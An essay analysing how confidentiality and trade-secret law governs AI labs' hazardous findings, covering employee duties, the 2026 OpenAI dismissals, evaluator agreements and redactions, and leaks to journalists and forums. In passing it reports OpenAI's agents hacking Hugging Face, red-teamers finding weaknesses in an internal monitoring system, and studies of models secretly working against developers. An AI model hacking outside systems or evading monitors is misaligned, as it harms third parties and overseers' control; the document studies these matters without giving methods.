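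The statutory definition of a trade secret has since made the boundary less clear. A 2020 case concerned travel agents who had taken client information from Trailfinders to a competitor. The judge began with the duty of fidelity and Goulding J's classes, as NIPC Law's *Trade Secrets* (2020) recounts, but he also held that the definition in the EU directive covers know-how. Panopticon's *The Trade Secrets Regulations and Faccenda Class 2 Information* calls this surprising, because the directive preserves employees' freedom to use experience and skills "honestly acquired" at work. The article raises the possibility that the judge meant only know-how that an employee had acquired unlawfully, in which case the decision adds little to *Roger Bullivant*.

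Goulding J let former employees use know-how so that they could earn a living. The Court of Appeal left open whether an employer should have more protection against a person who merely sells confidential information to a third party. Someone who posts a lab's know-how online for free is also not earning a living from their skill, so a lab could argue that they should not have the same freedom. This argument seems good but is untested for AI research, and a careful lab would cover the point in the contract.

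### Contract terms after the job ends

A contract clause that stops a former employee from using know-how is not automatically enforceable. English courts treat a clause that limits a person's future work as a restraint of trade, and refuse to enforce it unless it protects a legitimate interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. Goulding J thought that a clause restraining competition for a reasonable time and within a reasonable area could protect know-how. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and said that a restrictive clause had to be necessary to protect a trade secret or to stop a former employee from exploiting personal influence over customers.

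Employers can still get some of the same protection indirectly. In *Thomas v Farr* (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld a clause that barred a senior executive of an insurance broker from working in the same field for a year. Toulson LJ reasoned that a non-compete clause can be justified where confidential information is hard to tell from the rest, because a promise of confidentiality alone is then hard to police. In AI research, a training method may lose much of its lead within a year. But a non-compete clause does not stop a former employee from publishing.

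A clause that forbids a former employee to publish a safeguard bypass is much easier to defend against a restraint-of-trade challenge, since few people earn their living by publishing bypasses. A security researcher who earns a living from bug bounties might have a stronger objection to a lifelong ban on discussing a software flaw.

Most American frontier developers are based in California, where non-compete clauses in employment contracts are void by statute. Since 2024 this has applied regardless of where or when the employee signed. California's courts also reject the theory of "inevitable disclosure", under which courts in some other states have barred people from taking a job because they could hardly avoid using a former employer's secrets in it. A researcher can therefore leave one lab and immediately join its closest rival, and the first lab has to rely on a confidentiality agreement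 and trade secret law to protect its training methods.

Labs therefore have a strong reason to draft confidentiality agreements broadly, and critics say that some of these agreements are in effect non-competes. A California appeal court reached that conclusion about a trading firm's agreement in *Brown v TGS Management* (2020). It refused to enforce the terms because they defined confidential information so widely that a former employee could hardly work in the securities industry without using some of it.

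OpenAI now makes a similar complaint about Apple. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and its chief hardware officer, the former Apple employee Tang Tan, alleging that they used recruits to steal trade secrets. OpenAI denies this, and in November it filed counterclaims accusing Apple of "expansive employment restraints" that limit OpenAI's access to engineers (Larson, *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*). OpenAI says that 400 people have left Apple to join it and that Apple's employment practices "trap" those who want to go (Inquisitr, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*, 2026). If the court agrees, OpenAI's own researchers could use the same argument against OpenAI.

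### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

In 2024 OpenAI also tried to restrict criticism by asking departing staff to sign an exit agreement that included a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Its documents provided for cancelling vested equity, the stake an employee has already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked nearly $2 million to stay free to warn the public.

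Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone declined to sign. He accepted that the provision should never have been in the documents and said he had not known about it. Soon afterwards, the blog post *OpenAI exodus* complained that he had so far offered former staff only a private conversation. The company backed down under pressure from press coverage.

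Kokotajlo did not have to sue for his equity, so no court ruled on the terms. If OpenAI had offered the equity as pay and never mentioned the condition, he could have argued that cancelling it breached the original contract. California also restricts terms that stop workers from describing unlawful conduct at work, but that would have helped him less, because many of the dangers he wanted to discuss involved nothing illegal.

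A ban on disparagement is a poor way to protect a hazardous finding, because it bars criticism that reveals no secrets and does not stop someone from publishing a safeguard bypass without criticising the lab that made the model. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. They also accepted that anyone reporting a risk should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). OpenAI replied that unauthorised disclosures could benefit malicious actors, including rival countries.

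Labs and the signatories hardly disagree about safeguard bypasses, since the signatories did not ask for a right to publish dangerous techniques. They would disagree about capability results, because a lab can call a result a hazard while an employee calls it a warning, and both may be right.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 had campaigned against model designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about such a design in OpenAI's Astra model, and the company opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Its security staff asked Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times reports that the company suspected them of telling an outsider about its designs. Balesni says the investigators named the outsider as Ryan Greenblatt,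 then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. The investigators found that some of the three had set their chats with him on the messaging app Signal to delete automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

OpenAI says that a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, printed in full in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), also refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers have discussed, and denies that their safety concerns played any part. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company also said the three had broken its policies more than once,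 and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI told reporters that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In an open letter of 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they were not the source of the article, which had damaged their own work towards an agreement between companies to limit such designs. Each also gave a separate account:

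- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that investigated a hack by OpenAI's agents. He says that a manager told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and the letter adds that the company was still developing its policies for that inquiry while the work was under way.
- Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal against less readable designs. He says that he had permission to speak to him and took out company secrets first.
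- Wang says that the company gave her reason as access to an executive's email. It had granted the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT staff to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI has not named the information that the three supposedly mishandled, and they say that it gave them no written reasons. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the press. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi is sceptical of the company but concedes that an employer may have legal reasons for saying little about a dismissal. The published evidence does not settle who is right, but it shows that the two sides disagree about whether the employer made its expectations clear, which is one of the points in *Faccenda*. The researchers' main request on that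 subject was for written rules on working with outside safety organisations.

Neither side is known to have sued the other. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November, but such a letter does not give the researchers a legal claim.

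### Why employers dismiss more often than they sue

A Californian employer can normally dismiss someone without proving anything, unless the law forbids the reason. English employees with enough service have more protection. An employer accused of unfairly dismissing one of them over a leak must have honestly believed in the misconduct, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation, but it does not have to prove that the leak happened.

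A lab that sues must prove misuse, which is harder when messages delete themselves. According to Farrer & Co's *Information Matters*, courts expect a claimant to define the secret precisely, especially when seeking an injunction. The lab must also disclose relevant documents to the other side, and the employee may bring claims of their own.

Even a commercially simple dispute can last for years. Goldenfry, a Yorkshire food manufacturer, sued three former senior employees who had used its trade secrets to help win a £5 million contract for supermarket gravy granules. The dispute took three years, according to *How to protect your trade secrets*. The judge, Behrens, heard nine days of evidence and argument on liability alone.

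Dismissal is faster and immediately cuts off access to the lab's systems. It is also visible to everyone who still works there. OpenAI had already used it in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Korbak reported after his own dismissal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. That fear may prevent some leaks, but it may also stop an employee from telling an evaluator about a dangerous capability result.

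Dismissal also reduces the employee's duties. The duty of fidelity ends with the job, and without an express term a former employee has to protect only trade secrets and material of similar confidentiality. A lab that dismisses a researcher for careless talk about know-how may free that researcher to use it at a competitor. If the dismissal is a serious breach of contract by the employer, English law also releases the employee from any non-compete clause (*General Billposting v Atkinson*, House of Lords, 1909). The equitable duty to protect trade secrets and similar material should survive.

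A contract that provides for forfeiture, the loss of unpaid bonuses or equity, can deter a leak without a trial. English courts treat such a term as an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects, but preventing the spread of a dangerous technique is a substantial interest. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that a person who believes that speaking is a duty may do so despite the threat of losing a large sum. A thief with a wealthy buyer could accept the loss because the sale would cover it.

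Damages are even less useful against an individual, because a leaked training method might cost a lab more than any researcher could repay. An employer with a commercial loss will therefore often prefer to sue the company that hired the researcher. Apple got a quick result this way in October, when OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets after a judge indicated that he was likely to issue an order. An injunction against a former employee can also help if the lab learns of a planned disclosure in time. In the United States, prosecutors may bring criminal charges for the theft of AI secrets, but the employer does not control that decision.

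### Once a finding is out

After a leak, the employer's powers are most useful for protecting the training method. If only an outline of the method has leaked, a court order or an express promise that stops former employees from disclosing the rest can preserve part of the lab's lead. Similarly, if a capability score is public, the employer can still protect the test procedure.

Once an employee has posted a complete safeguard bypass, the lab has much less left to protect. It can dismiss the employee, cancel their equity and win damages, but other people can still copy the technique. An injunction might keep the employee from publishing improved versions, though strangers can make those too.

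When a software flaw leaks, the urgent task is to help the product's maker fix it before attackers use it. The employee who leaked the flaw may understand it better than anyone else. The lab can instruct them to help while they are still on staff, but once it has dismissed them, it can usually only ask.

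## Outside evaluators and partners bound by contract

Labs also share hazardous findings, and the means of making them, with people they do not employ. Evaluators and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, often use it before its release, as do early-access customers, usually companies trying it out in their own work. Labs pay bug-bounty participants to report faults. None of them owes the lab an employee's duty of fidelity, so the lab's main protection is whatever agreement it gets them to sign.

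### What the agreements cover

How much a confidentiality agreement protects depends on how it defines confidential information. A narrow definition that covers only what the lab hands over and marks as secret would miss most safeguard bypasses, because the red-teamer usually discovers them and tells the lab. A broad definition covers everything the outsider learns through their access. Most agreements exclude information that is public or that the recipient already had or developed independently.

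A lab may require its consent before an evaluator publishes confidential information. Reuters saw an evaluation contract that could impose this restriction on the evaluator's reports. If a contract defines confidential information broadly, such a clause can give the lab control of the whole report. A right to redact gives less control, because the lab can remove passages but the rest still appears.

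Secrecy agreements between companies often expire after a few years. That may be long enough to protect a training method, but not a way to bypass the safeguards of a model that people have downloaded. The equitable duty of confidence may not protect the information after the agreement expires. In *Vercoe v Rutland* (2010), a High Court dispute over a business proposal, Sales J said that where the parties have agreed how confidential information may be used, the general law ordinarily adds no wider duties. An evaluator whose three-year promise has expired could cite this to argue that it no longer has to keep the findings secret. A lab can avoid this problem by setting no end date on the duty to protect findings it considers dangerous.

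Labs also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors, especially embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab using its systems. Reuters reports that negotiators discussed having lab employees watch these teams, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such a bar might well be enforceable even in California, where employment non-competes are void, because the state's Supreme Court held in *Ixchel v Biogen* (2020) that courts should ask whether a restraint between businesses is reasonable. But few organisations can do this work. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise in early 2026, which it could not have done under an exclusive agreement with one of them. Barring only the individual researchers would let their organisation keep assessing other labs.

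An evaluator can take its own precautions to reduce the risk. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codename. Even so, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

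Early-access agreements need an exception that lets customers report software flaws. A customer that uses a new model to search for vulnerabilities may find one in another company's product, and a promise to keep all the model's output secret would stop the customer from warning that company.

Bounty agreements mostly pay researchers to keep their findings confidential. OpenAI's 2025 bounty for a bypass of its biological safeguards offered $25,000 for one technique that worked on all ten test questions, and it required participants to accept a non-disclosure agreement covering their findings. Such an agreement can bind someone who probably owes no equitable duty of confidence because they worked out the bypass alone. It does not bind someone who already has a bypass and would rather publish it than be paid.

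### Staff who did not sign

A contract binds only its parties. If an evaluator signs as an organisation, the lab can sue the organisation, but it has no contract claim against a researcher who later leaves and talks. The researcher has probably promised secrecy to the evaluator, but the evaluator may not want to sue. Since 1999 an English statute has let the parties to a contract give someone else the right to enforce it, so the evaluator's staff agreements could give the lab that right. A lab and an evaluator could also let a software maker enforce their promise of secrecy about a flaw in its product. The statute does not let the parties impose duties on anyone who has not agreed.

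Equity can bind people who have no contract with the owner of confidential information. In *Saltman*, an intermediary had placed the order, so the owner of the drawings had no contract with the firm that misused them, but the Court of Appeal still held the firm liable to the owner. An evaluator's researcher who knows that a result came from a lab's unreleased model is in much the same position as that firm. The duty continues after the researcher changes jobs, but the researcher remains free to use general skill in testing models, as a former employee of the lab would.

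When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to help read the logs, according to Hindustan Times. To bring a contract claim against such a contractor, a lab needs the contractor's own signature. Otherwise, it must show that the contractor knew the material was confidential, which is easy for internal logs but harder for a technique mentioned in conversation.

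### Whose secret is the capability result?

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model with its own procedure and finds that the model can help with a dangerous task. English law does not treat information as property, so control over the finding depends on who owes secrecy to whom.

An evaluator that finds a result by testing a lab's secret model has a weak claim to have developed the result independently, even if the lab did not know about it. The usual exclusion for independent development applies only to work done without the other side's confidential material. If the contract does not cover such results, equity probably also favours the lab, because a reasonable evaluator would realise that it was given the model to assess it, not to publicise what it could do.

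If the evaluator devised the test procedure before the evaluation, the lab cannot stop the evaluator from publishing it unless the contract covers it, because the lab did not supply it. A lab that receives the procedure in confidence owes secrecy to the evaluator. The procedure may be the more dangerous part of the finding, since it might bring out the same ability in other models. A contract meant to contain the hazard would require both sides to agree before either releases the procedure.

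Once the lab releases the model, the evaluator can run its test on the public version and, unless it has promised otherwise, publish the score.

OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside organisations make a similar distinction. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Transluce is examining the company's alignment tests but cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Apollo Research is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developer. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

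### The dispute over publication

The autumn's argument about these terms began on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators embedded access and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In an open letter that month, evaluators asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

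On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page accord, the companies promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, bring in outside auditors, and let an independent committee examine the auditors' findings. It has no rules on how the reviews should work, including who decides what an auditor may publish. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which gives an evaluator no legal claim.

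As of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position in some talks. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over full reports but redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

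These statements are compatible with the September promises only if independence means freedom to state a conclusion but not to publish the evidence for it. Marc Warner, chief executive of Faculty, the first firm Anthropic named as an embedded evaluator, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. On 14 October METR proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and that the public learn of any redactions or limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which CNA describes. OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November.

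The terms still vary a good deal, even for the same evaluator:

| Agreement in 2026 | The lab's power over the text | What the evaluator may say about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four labs, February to March | Each lab could remove its own non-public information, or quit without explanation | METR noted cuts only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October | Anthropic could remove any non-public information | Whether it had done so, and whether findings depended on what it removed |
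| Anthropic's first tier, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Anthropic must approve publication | No right reported |
| Anthropic's third tier, used by METR | Narrowly defined redactions, but no veto over findings | METR may challenge them publicly without revealing the content |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research, from November | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect the conclusions |

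The three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed called the November terms a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi agrees that the evaluators get far less access than employees do. Their engagements are short, they cannot read the company's Slack, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

### What the labs withheld

METR's study of Anthropic shows how much a right to redact can remove. In return for access to internal data and about 15 staff interviews, METR let Anthropic cut anything non-public from the report of about 100 pages it gave the company. Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the cuts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks to further progress. METR could still say publicly that it had seen no significant bottleneck for the next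 12 months, and that it was not confident about this.

METR also published a table of the important evidence, marking what it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the content, according to the text reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

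OpenAI redacted METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face hack. The two nonprofits also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. In a separate exercise, one employee from each nonprofit spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of those findings too.

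### Containing a hazard or controlling the verdict

There is a good case for redacting a passage that would work as instructions. Anthropic's fear of giving other developers a roadmap is reasonable, since a detailed account of what speeds up research is close to a collection of training methods. Readers can learn that research has roughly doubled in speed without learning how. The redactions also did not prevent METR from criticizing Anthropic. METR published its estimate in the month of the company's stock market debut and, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, added that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had already found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

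But a lab can influence an evaluator's verdict without redacting anything. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with four labs, METR says that its need for good relations with companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood admitted that the risk of deterring labs from inviting evaluators had shaped their judgement calls. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for access. Readers can see where a lab has openly redacted a passage, but they can't see what an evaluator decided not to write.

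METR judges visible redactions by how much the lab removed, whether the stated reason is right, whether the cut balances the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing material matters to any disagreement with the lab. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applies these criteria to five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. METR accepted all five, but noted that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

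Readers who cannot see the missing text can still ask what kind of information was removed. A lab containing a hazard would probably remove a method, such as the settings behind a score, and leave the result. Removing the result while leaving reassuring commentary would suggest that the cut was made for some other reason. The bottleneck analysis is harder to judge because it might contain useful research directions but also bears directly on how fast the danger will grow.

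Knowing who has read the full text also helps. A hazard is a reason to withhold a passage from the public, but not from an official body that is unlikely to leak it. thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the complete METR report. If a lab refused to show a passage even to a trustworthy reader with no commercial interest, it would be hard to believe that danger was its reason.

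Time provides another check on secrecy about weaknesses like those in OpenAI's monitoring system. Publishing them before the company has fixed them could help someone evade the system, but this reason for secrecy weakens with each repair. If the passages remain secret long after OpenAI has fixed the problems, the company will need to give another reason.

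## People who never agreed to secrecy

A leaked finding soon reaches people who made no promise to the lab. No contract binds them, but equity sometimes does, because judges in confidence cases consider what a person knew as well as what they agreed to. English courts developed most of the rules in disputes over a spy's memoirs, a mosquito net and a travel agent's customer lists.

### The *Spycatcher* case

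Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5, moved to Australia and wrote a memoir, *Spycatcher*. Among other things, he alleged that a former head of the service had been a Soviet spy. The British government sued in Australia to stop the book. In June 1986 the *Observer* and the *Guardian* printed short articles that described the case and outlined some of his allegations, and the government obtained interim injunctions against both papers in England. The *Sunday Times* later bought the British serial rights from Wright's Australian publisher and printed a long extract on 12 July 1987, two days before the book came out in the United States.

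None of the newspapers had promised the government anything. The House of Lords ended the litigation with its decision in *A.-G. v. Guardian Newspapers (No. 2)* (1990), also called the *Observer* case. The judges held that a third party who knows that information is confidential normally has a duty to keep it confidential. The *Sunday Times* had broken that duty and had to hand over its profits from the extract. Most of the judges excused the other two papers because their articles gave little detail and did not damage the public interest. By then the book was on sale around the world, so the court refused to stop any newspaper from printing more of it.

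The *Sunday Times* had argued that American publication was about to make the book public anyway, and one judge in the Court of Appeal agreed. Lord Goff thought that this judge had promoted "a plea in mitigation to the status of a substantive defence", since the contents were still secret on 12 July. By the same reasoning, a news site that published a lab's secret training method could not defend itself by showing that a rival planned to publish it two days later. If the leak concerned a software flaw, two days might be long enough for the product's maker to release a fix.

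### Lord Goff's rule and its limits

Lord Goff said that a duty of confidence arises when confidential information reaches someone who "has notice, or is held to have agreed, that the information is confidential", and it would be just to stop them disclosing it. Megarry had referred to information that the claimant "imparted", which suggests that somebody has to hand it over. Lord Goff did not require this. In his examples, a passer-by would owe a duty after picking up an obviously confidential document that an electric fan had blown out of a window into a crowded street, or a private diary that its owner had dropped.

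Lord Goff set three limits on the duty of confidence. It does not cover information in the public domain, it does not cover useless or trivial information, and it does not apply when a public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in keeping confidences. He added that the public interest may require disclosure only to the proper authority. An allegation of wrongdoing does not justify disclosure unless, after reasonable investigation, it looks credible and comes from an apparently reliable source.

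If a lab employee leaves a printed test procedure on a train, and the pages carry the lab's name and a secrecy marking, the finder has notice that it is confidential. An unmarked sheet describing a safeguard bypass is a harder case. The finder may see at once that it is dangerous, but dangerous documents are not always confidential, and a hobbyist might have written this one for everyone to read. Lord Goff regarded information about national security as confidential by its nature, so a paper on how a model can help with weapons might give notice by its content alone. However, he was discussing government secrets, and he knew of no ground in English civil law except breach of confidence for stopping publication of such material.

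A case about a school entrance exam extended the rule. Suesspicious Minds' *Eleven plus and Spycatcher* (2017) describes how a website owner, Mr Matalia, asked children who had sat Warwickshire's 11-plus test what was in it, then posted the information online before other candidates had taken the test. The council won an injunction, and the Court of Appeal rejected Matalia's appeal in 2017. According to Local Government Lawyer, the judges agreed that it would have been obvious to him, as to any reasonable person, that the council did not want the contents to spread. Dobson's *A test of confidence* (2017) draws from the case the general rule that the duty can bind someone who knows that information is confidential even if nobody broke a confidence in passing it on. The decision would help a lab or evaluator whose questions for testing dangerous abilities leaked in pieces through people who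 had seen them.

### Mrs Sig and the mosquito nets

The Supreme Court marked the limits of liability in the case of Mrs Sig, a former sales manager at Vestergaard. The company had found a way to mix insecticide into the plastic of its nets so that they kept killing mosquitoes for a long time. A consultant biologist, Ole Skovmand, did much of the work. In 2004 Mrs Sig and the head of production, Mr Larsen, left to start a competing firm, and Skovmand agreed to design its net. He started from Vestergaard's secret database, and Larsen knew this by July 2004. Mrs Sig had never had access to the database and believed that the recipes came from Skovmand's work for the new firm.

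In *Vestergaard Frandsen A/S v Bestnet Europe Limited* (2013), Lord Neuberger rejected every argument for holding Vestergaard's former employee liable. Her employment contract covered what she had learned in her job, and she had not learned the techniques there. He refused to read into it a promise never to help anyone misuse Vestergaard's secrets, even unknowingly, because such a term would be "almost penal in nature". Vestergaard also argued that she had joined in a common plan to make the net, but he compared her to a driver who takes a robber to a bank and is liable only if she knows about the robbery. Finally, Vestergaard argued that she had played with fire by setting up a business with Skovmand. Lord Neuberger replied that taking a risk may make dishonesty easier to prove, but is not enough by itself to make someone liable.

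All these answers rest on the idea that only agreement or knowledge can bind a person's conscience. Knowledge includes "blind-eye knowledge", which means suspecting the truth and deliberately avoiding confirming it. Carelessness or naivety alone does not make a helper liable, as Inforrm points out in its comment on the case. The Court of Appeal had already said that Mrs Sig "behaved reprehensibly in a number of ways", none of which was a breach of confidence.

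In 2024 the UK Supreme Court strengthened the position of helpers in *Lifestyle Equities CV and another v Ahmed and another*, holding that an accessory's liability can depend on knowledge even where the main wrongdoer is liable without any. An investor or a supplier of computing power who unknowingly helps a lab use a stolen training method is therefore in much the same position as Mrs Sig.

### The duty to ask questions

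Mrs Sig never held the secret. Someone who does hold it will find it harder to plead ignorance, although Lord Neuberger's wording left some doubt about how much harder. He described the usual defendant as a person who agreed, or "ought to have appreciated", that the information was confidential, but then said that the recipient "must have agreed, or must know". *Surreptitious takings of confidential information* had already noted in 1992 that nobody was sure how much a third party needed to know.

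The Court of Appeal gave a clearer answer in 2021, in a dispute between the travel agents Trailfinders and Travel Counsellors. More than 40 sales consultants had moved from Trailfinders to Travel Counsellors in 2016, according to Wiggin's *Court of Appeal upholds High Court decision*. Travel Counsellors' brochure encouraged recruits to bring their old customer lists. One recruit, Mr La Gette, told a Travel Counsellors employee that he was covering his tracks, then supplied the details of 313 people. NIPC Law's *Confidential Information* (2021) sets out Lord Justice Arnold's reasoning. If a reasonable person in the recipient's position would see that some of the information may be confidential to someone else, they might make enquiries. If they would have made enquiries and the recipient does not, the recipient owes a duty of confidence.

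Travel Counsellors argued that only blind-eye knowledge should count. Arnold LJ disagreed, because blind-eye knowledge concerns what was actually in the recipient's mind, whereas notice depends on what a reasonable person would have seen. The duty arose even though only part of the list was confidential, but it covered only that part. Nobody at Travel Counsellors had warned La Gette against bringing Trailfinders' information or asked him where the list came from. An honest answer would have revealed the source.

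The ruling does not cover a recipient who asks and is told a convincing lie. Since the duty arises from failing to ask, a recipient who asks honestly probably has no duty until they learn more. How much they need to ask depends on the facts. A lab that receives another lab's unpublished test procedure, for example, could hardly accept "a friend sent it" as an explanation.

### When an innocent recipient learns the truth

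Lord Neuberger said that someone who reasonably does not realise that information is confidential may have to respect the secret once they find out. He discussed *Lancashire Fires*, a 1996 case in which a Ms Magnall knew the details of a manufacturing process but not that it came from another company's secrets. The Court of Appeal granted an injunction against her and left open whether she should also pay. Lord Neuberger thought such an injunction might be justified once a person knew, or perhaps ought to know, that the information was confidential. But he could not see how a claimant could recover damages from Mrs Sig for the period when she honestly did not know.

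A lab that discovers a leak therefore has good reason to write promptly to everyone who may have the finding. The letter should identify the finding without describing it to people who have not seen it. It should also give some evidence, because receiving an accusation does not prove that the recipient knew it was true. Mrs Sig had known of Vestergaard's allegations since June 2005, but the trial judge did not reject her evidence that she had not realised they were true. A recipient with the lab's file on their computer would find it harder to claim ignorance, since a reasonable person would check where it came from.

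The law is less clear about work that an innocent recipient has already done. If a rival trained a model with a leaked method before the letter arrived, a court might stop the rival from using the method again, but the existing model would keep whatever ability it had gained. A rival that had paid for the method in good faith might claim the protection that property law gives to innocent buyers. *Surreptitious takings of confidential information* lists this protection among the ideas that judges have borrowed for confidence cases, but English courts have not settled how far it goes.

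### Five recipients

#### A rival that hires the researcher

When a recruit suggests a training method in their first month at a new lab, the lab has to consider whether a reasonable research manager would suspect that the method came from the recruit's previous employer. In the travel agents' case, the length of the list was a strong clue, since nobody could have memorised 313 sets of contact details. Algorithmic secrets often fit in a sentence, so that clue will usually be missing. There may be other signs, such as exact settings that would normally take months of experiments to find.

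A rival lab that hires a researcher can use the researcher's know-how, but if it ignores warning signs that a specific piece of information is secret, it owes the researcher's former lab a duty of confidence. Lord Neuberger thought it at least arguable that the rival could also be liable for what the researcher does in the course of the job, even if its managers suspect nothing.

The rival may also face a claim for conspiracy. Lewis Silkin's *Sporting data in the spotlight* (2020) describes a case about live racecourse information in which the data company SIS was not liable for breach of confidence because it neither knew nor should have known that the information was confidential. The Court of Appeal still held SIS liable for conspiring with bookmakers to injure the claimant by unlawful means, although it did not know that the means were unlawful. The judges disagreed about whether that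 knowledge was required. For a hiring lab, the safest course is to tell recruits not to bring secrets, ask about suspicious ideas and keep a record of the answers.

#### A journalist who receives a leaked file

An internal report on a model's dangerous abilities is likely to carry the lab's name and perhaps a warning against sharing it. A journalist who receives it then has notice that it is confidential and owes a duty of confidence, even without a contract. In a case that i-law summarises, a former employee gave the *Mail on Sunday* journals written by the Prince of Wales, who had sent copies to between 50 and 75 people in confidence. The Prince's solicitors told the newspaper that the journals were private and that someone had taken them from his office in breach of trust, but it published extracts. The Court of Appeal upheld judgment against the newspaper without a full trial.

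The journalist's best argument is therefore usually the public interest. According to New Law Journal's *Confidential information* (2007), the court in the Prince's case said that breaching the duty must be in the public interest, and that it was not enough for the subject to be of public interest. A journalist might meet that test when publishing a capability result that a lab had hidden, but not when publishing the procedure that produced it.

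In *Spycatcher*, Lord Griffiths suggested that an editor with a leak from the security service should ideally tell the government before publishing, so that a judge could decide, but he suspected this was too much to hope for. Editors have a reason to refuse, because an English court can stop a story before it appears, which American courts hardly ever do. The barristers' chambers 5RB reports that in 2017 a High Court judge granted the fund manager Brevan Howard an interim order barring Reuters from using five confidential documents.

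#### A forum user who reposts the file

A user who copies a safeguard bypass from one forum to another is in a similar position to Matalia, who knew the council wanted its test kept secret, if the original post says the bypass came from a lab's internal files. If the post contains only the technique, a reasonable reader may well assume another user invented it, and the reposter probably owes no duty of confidence.

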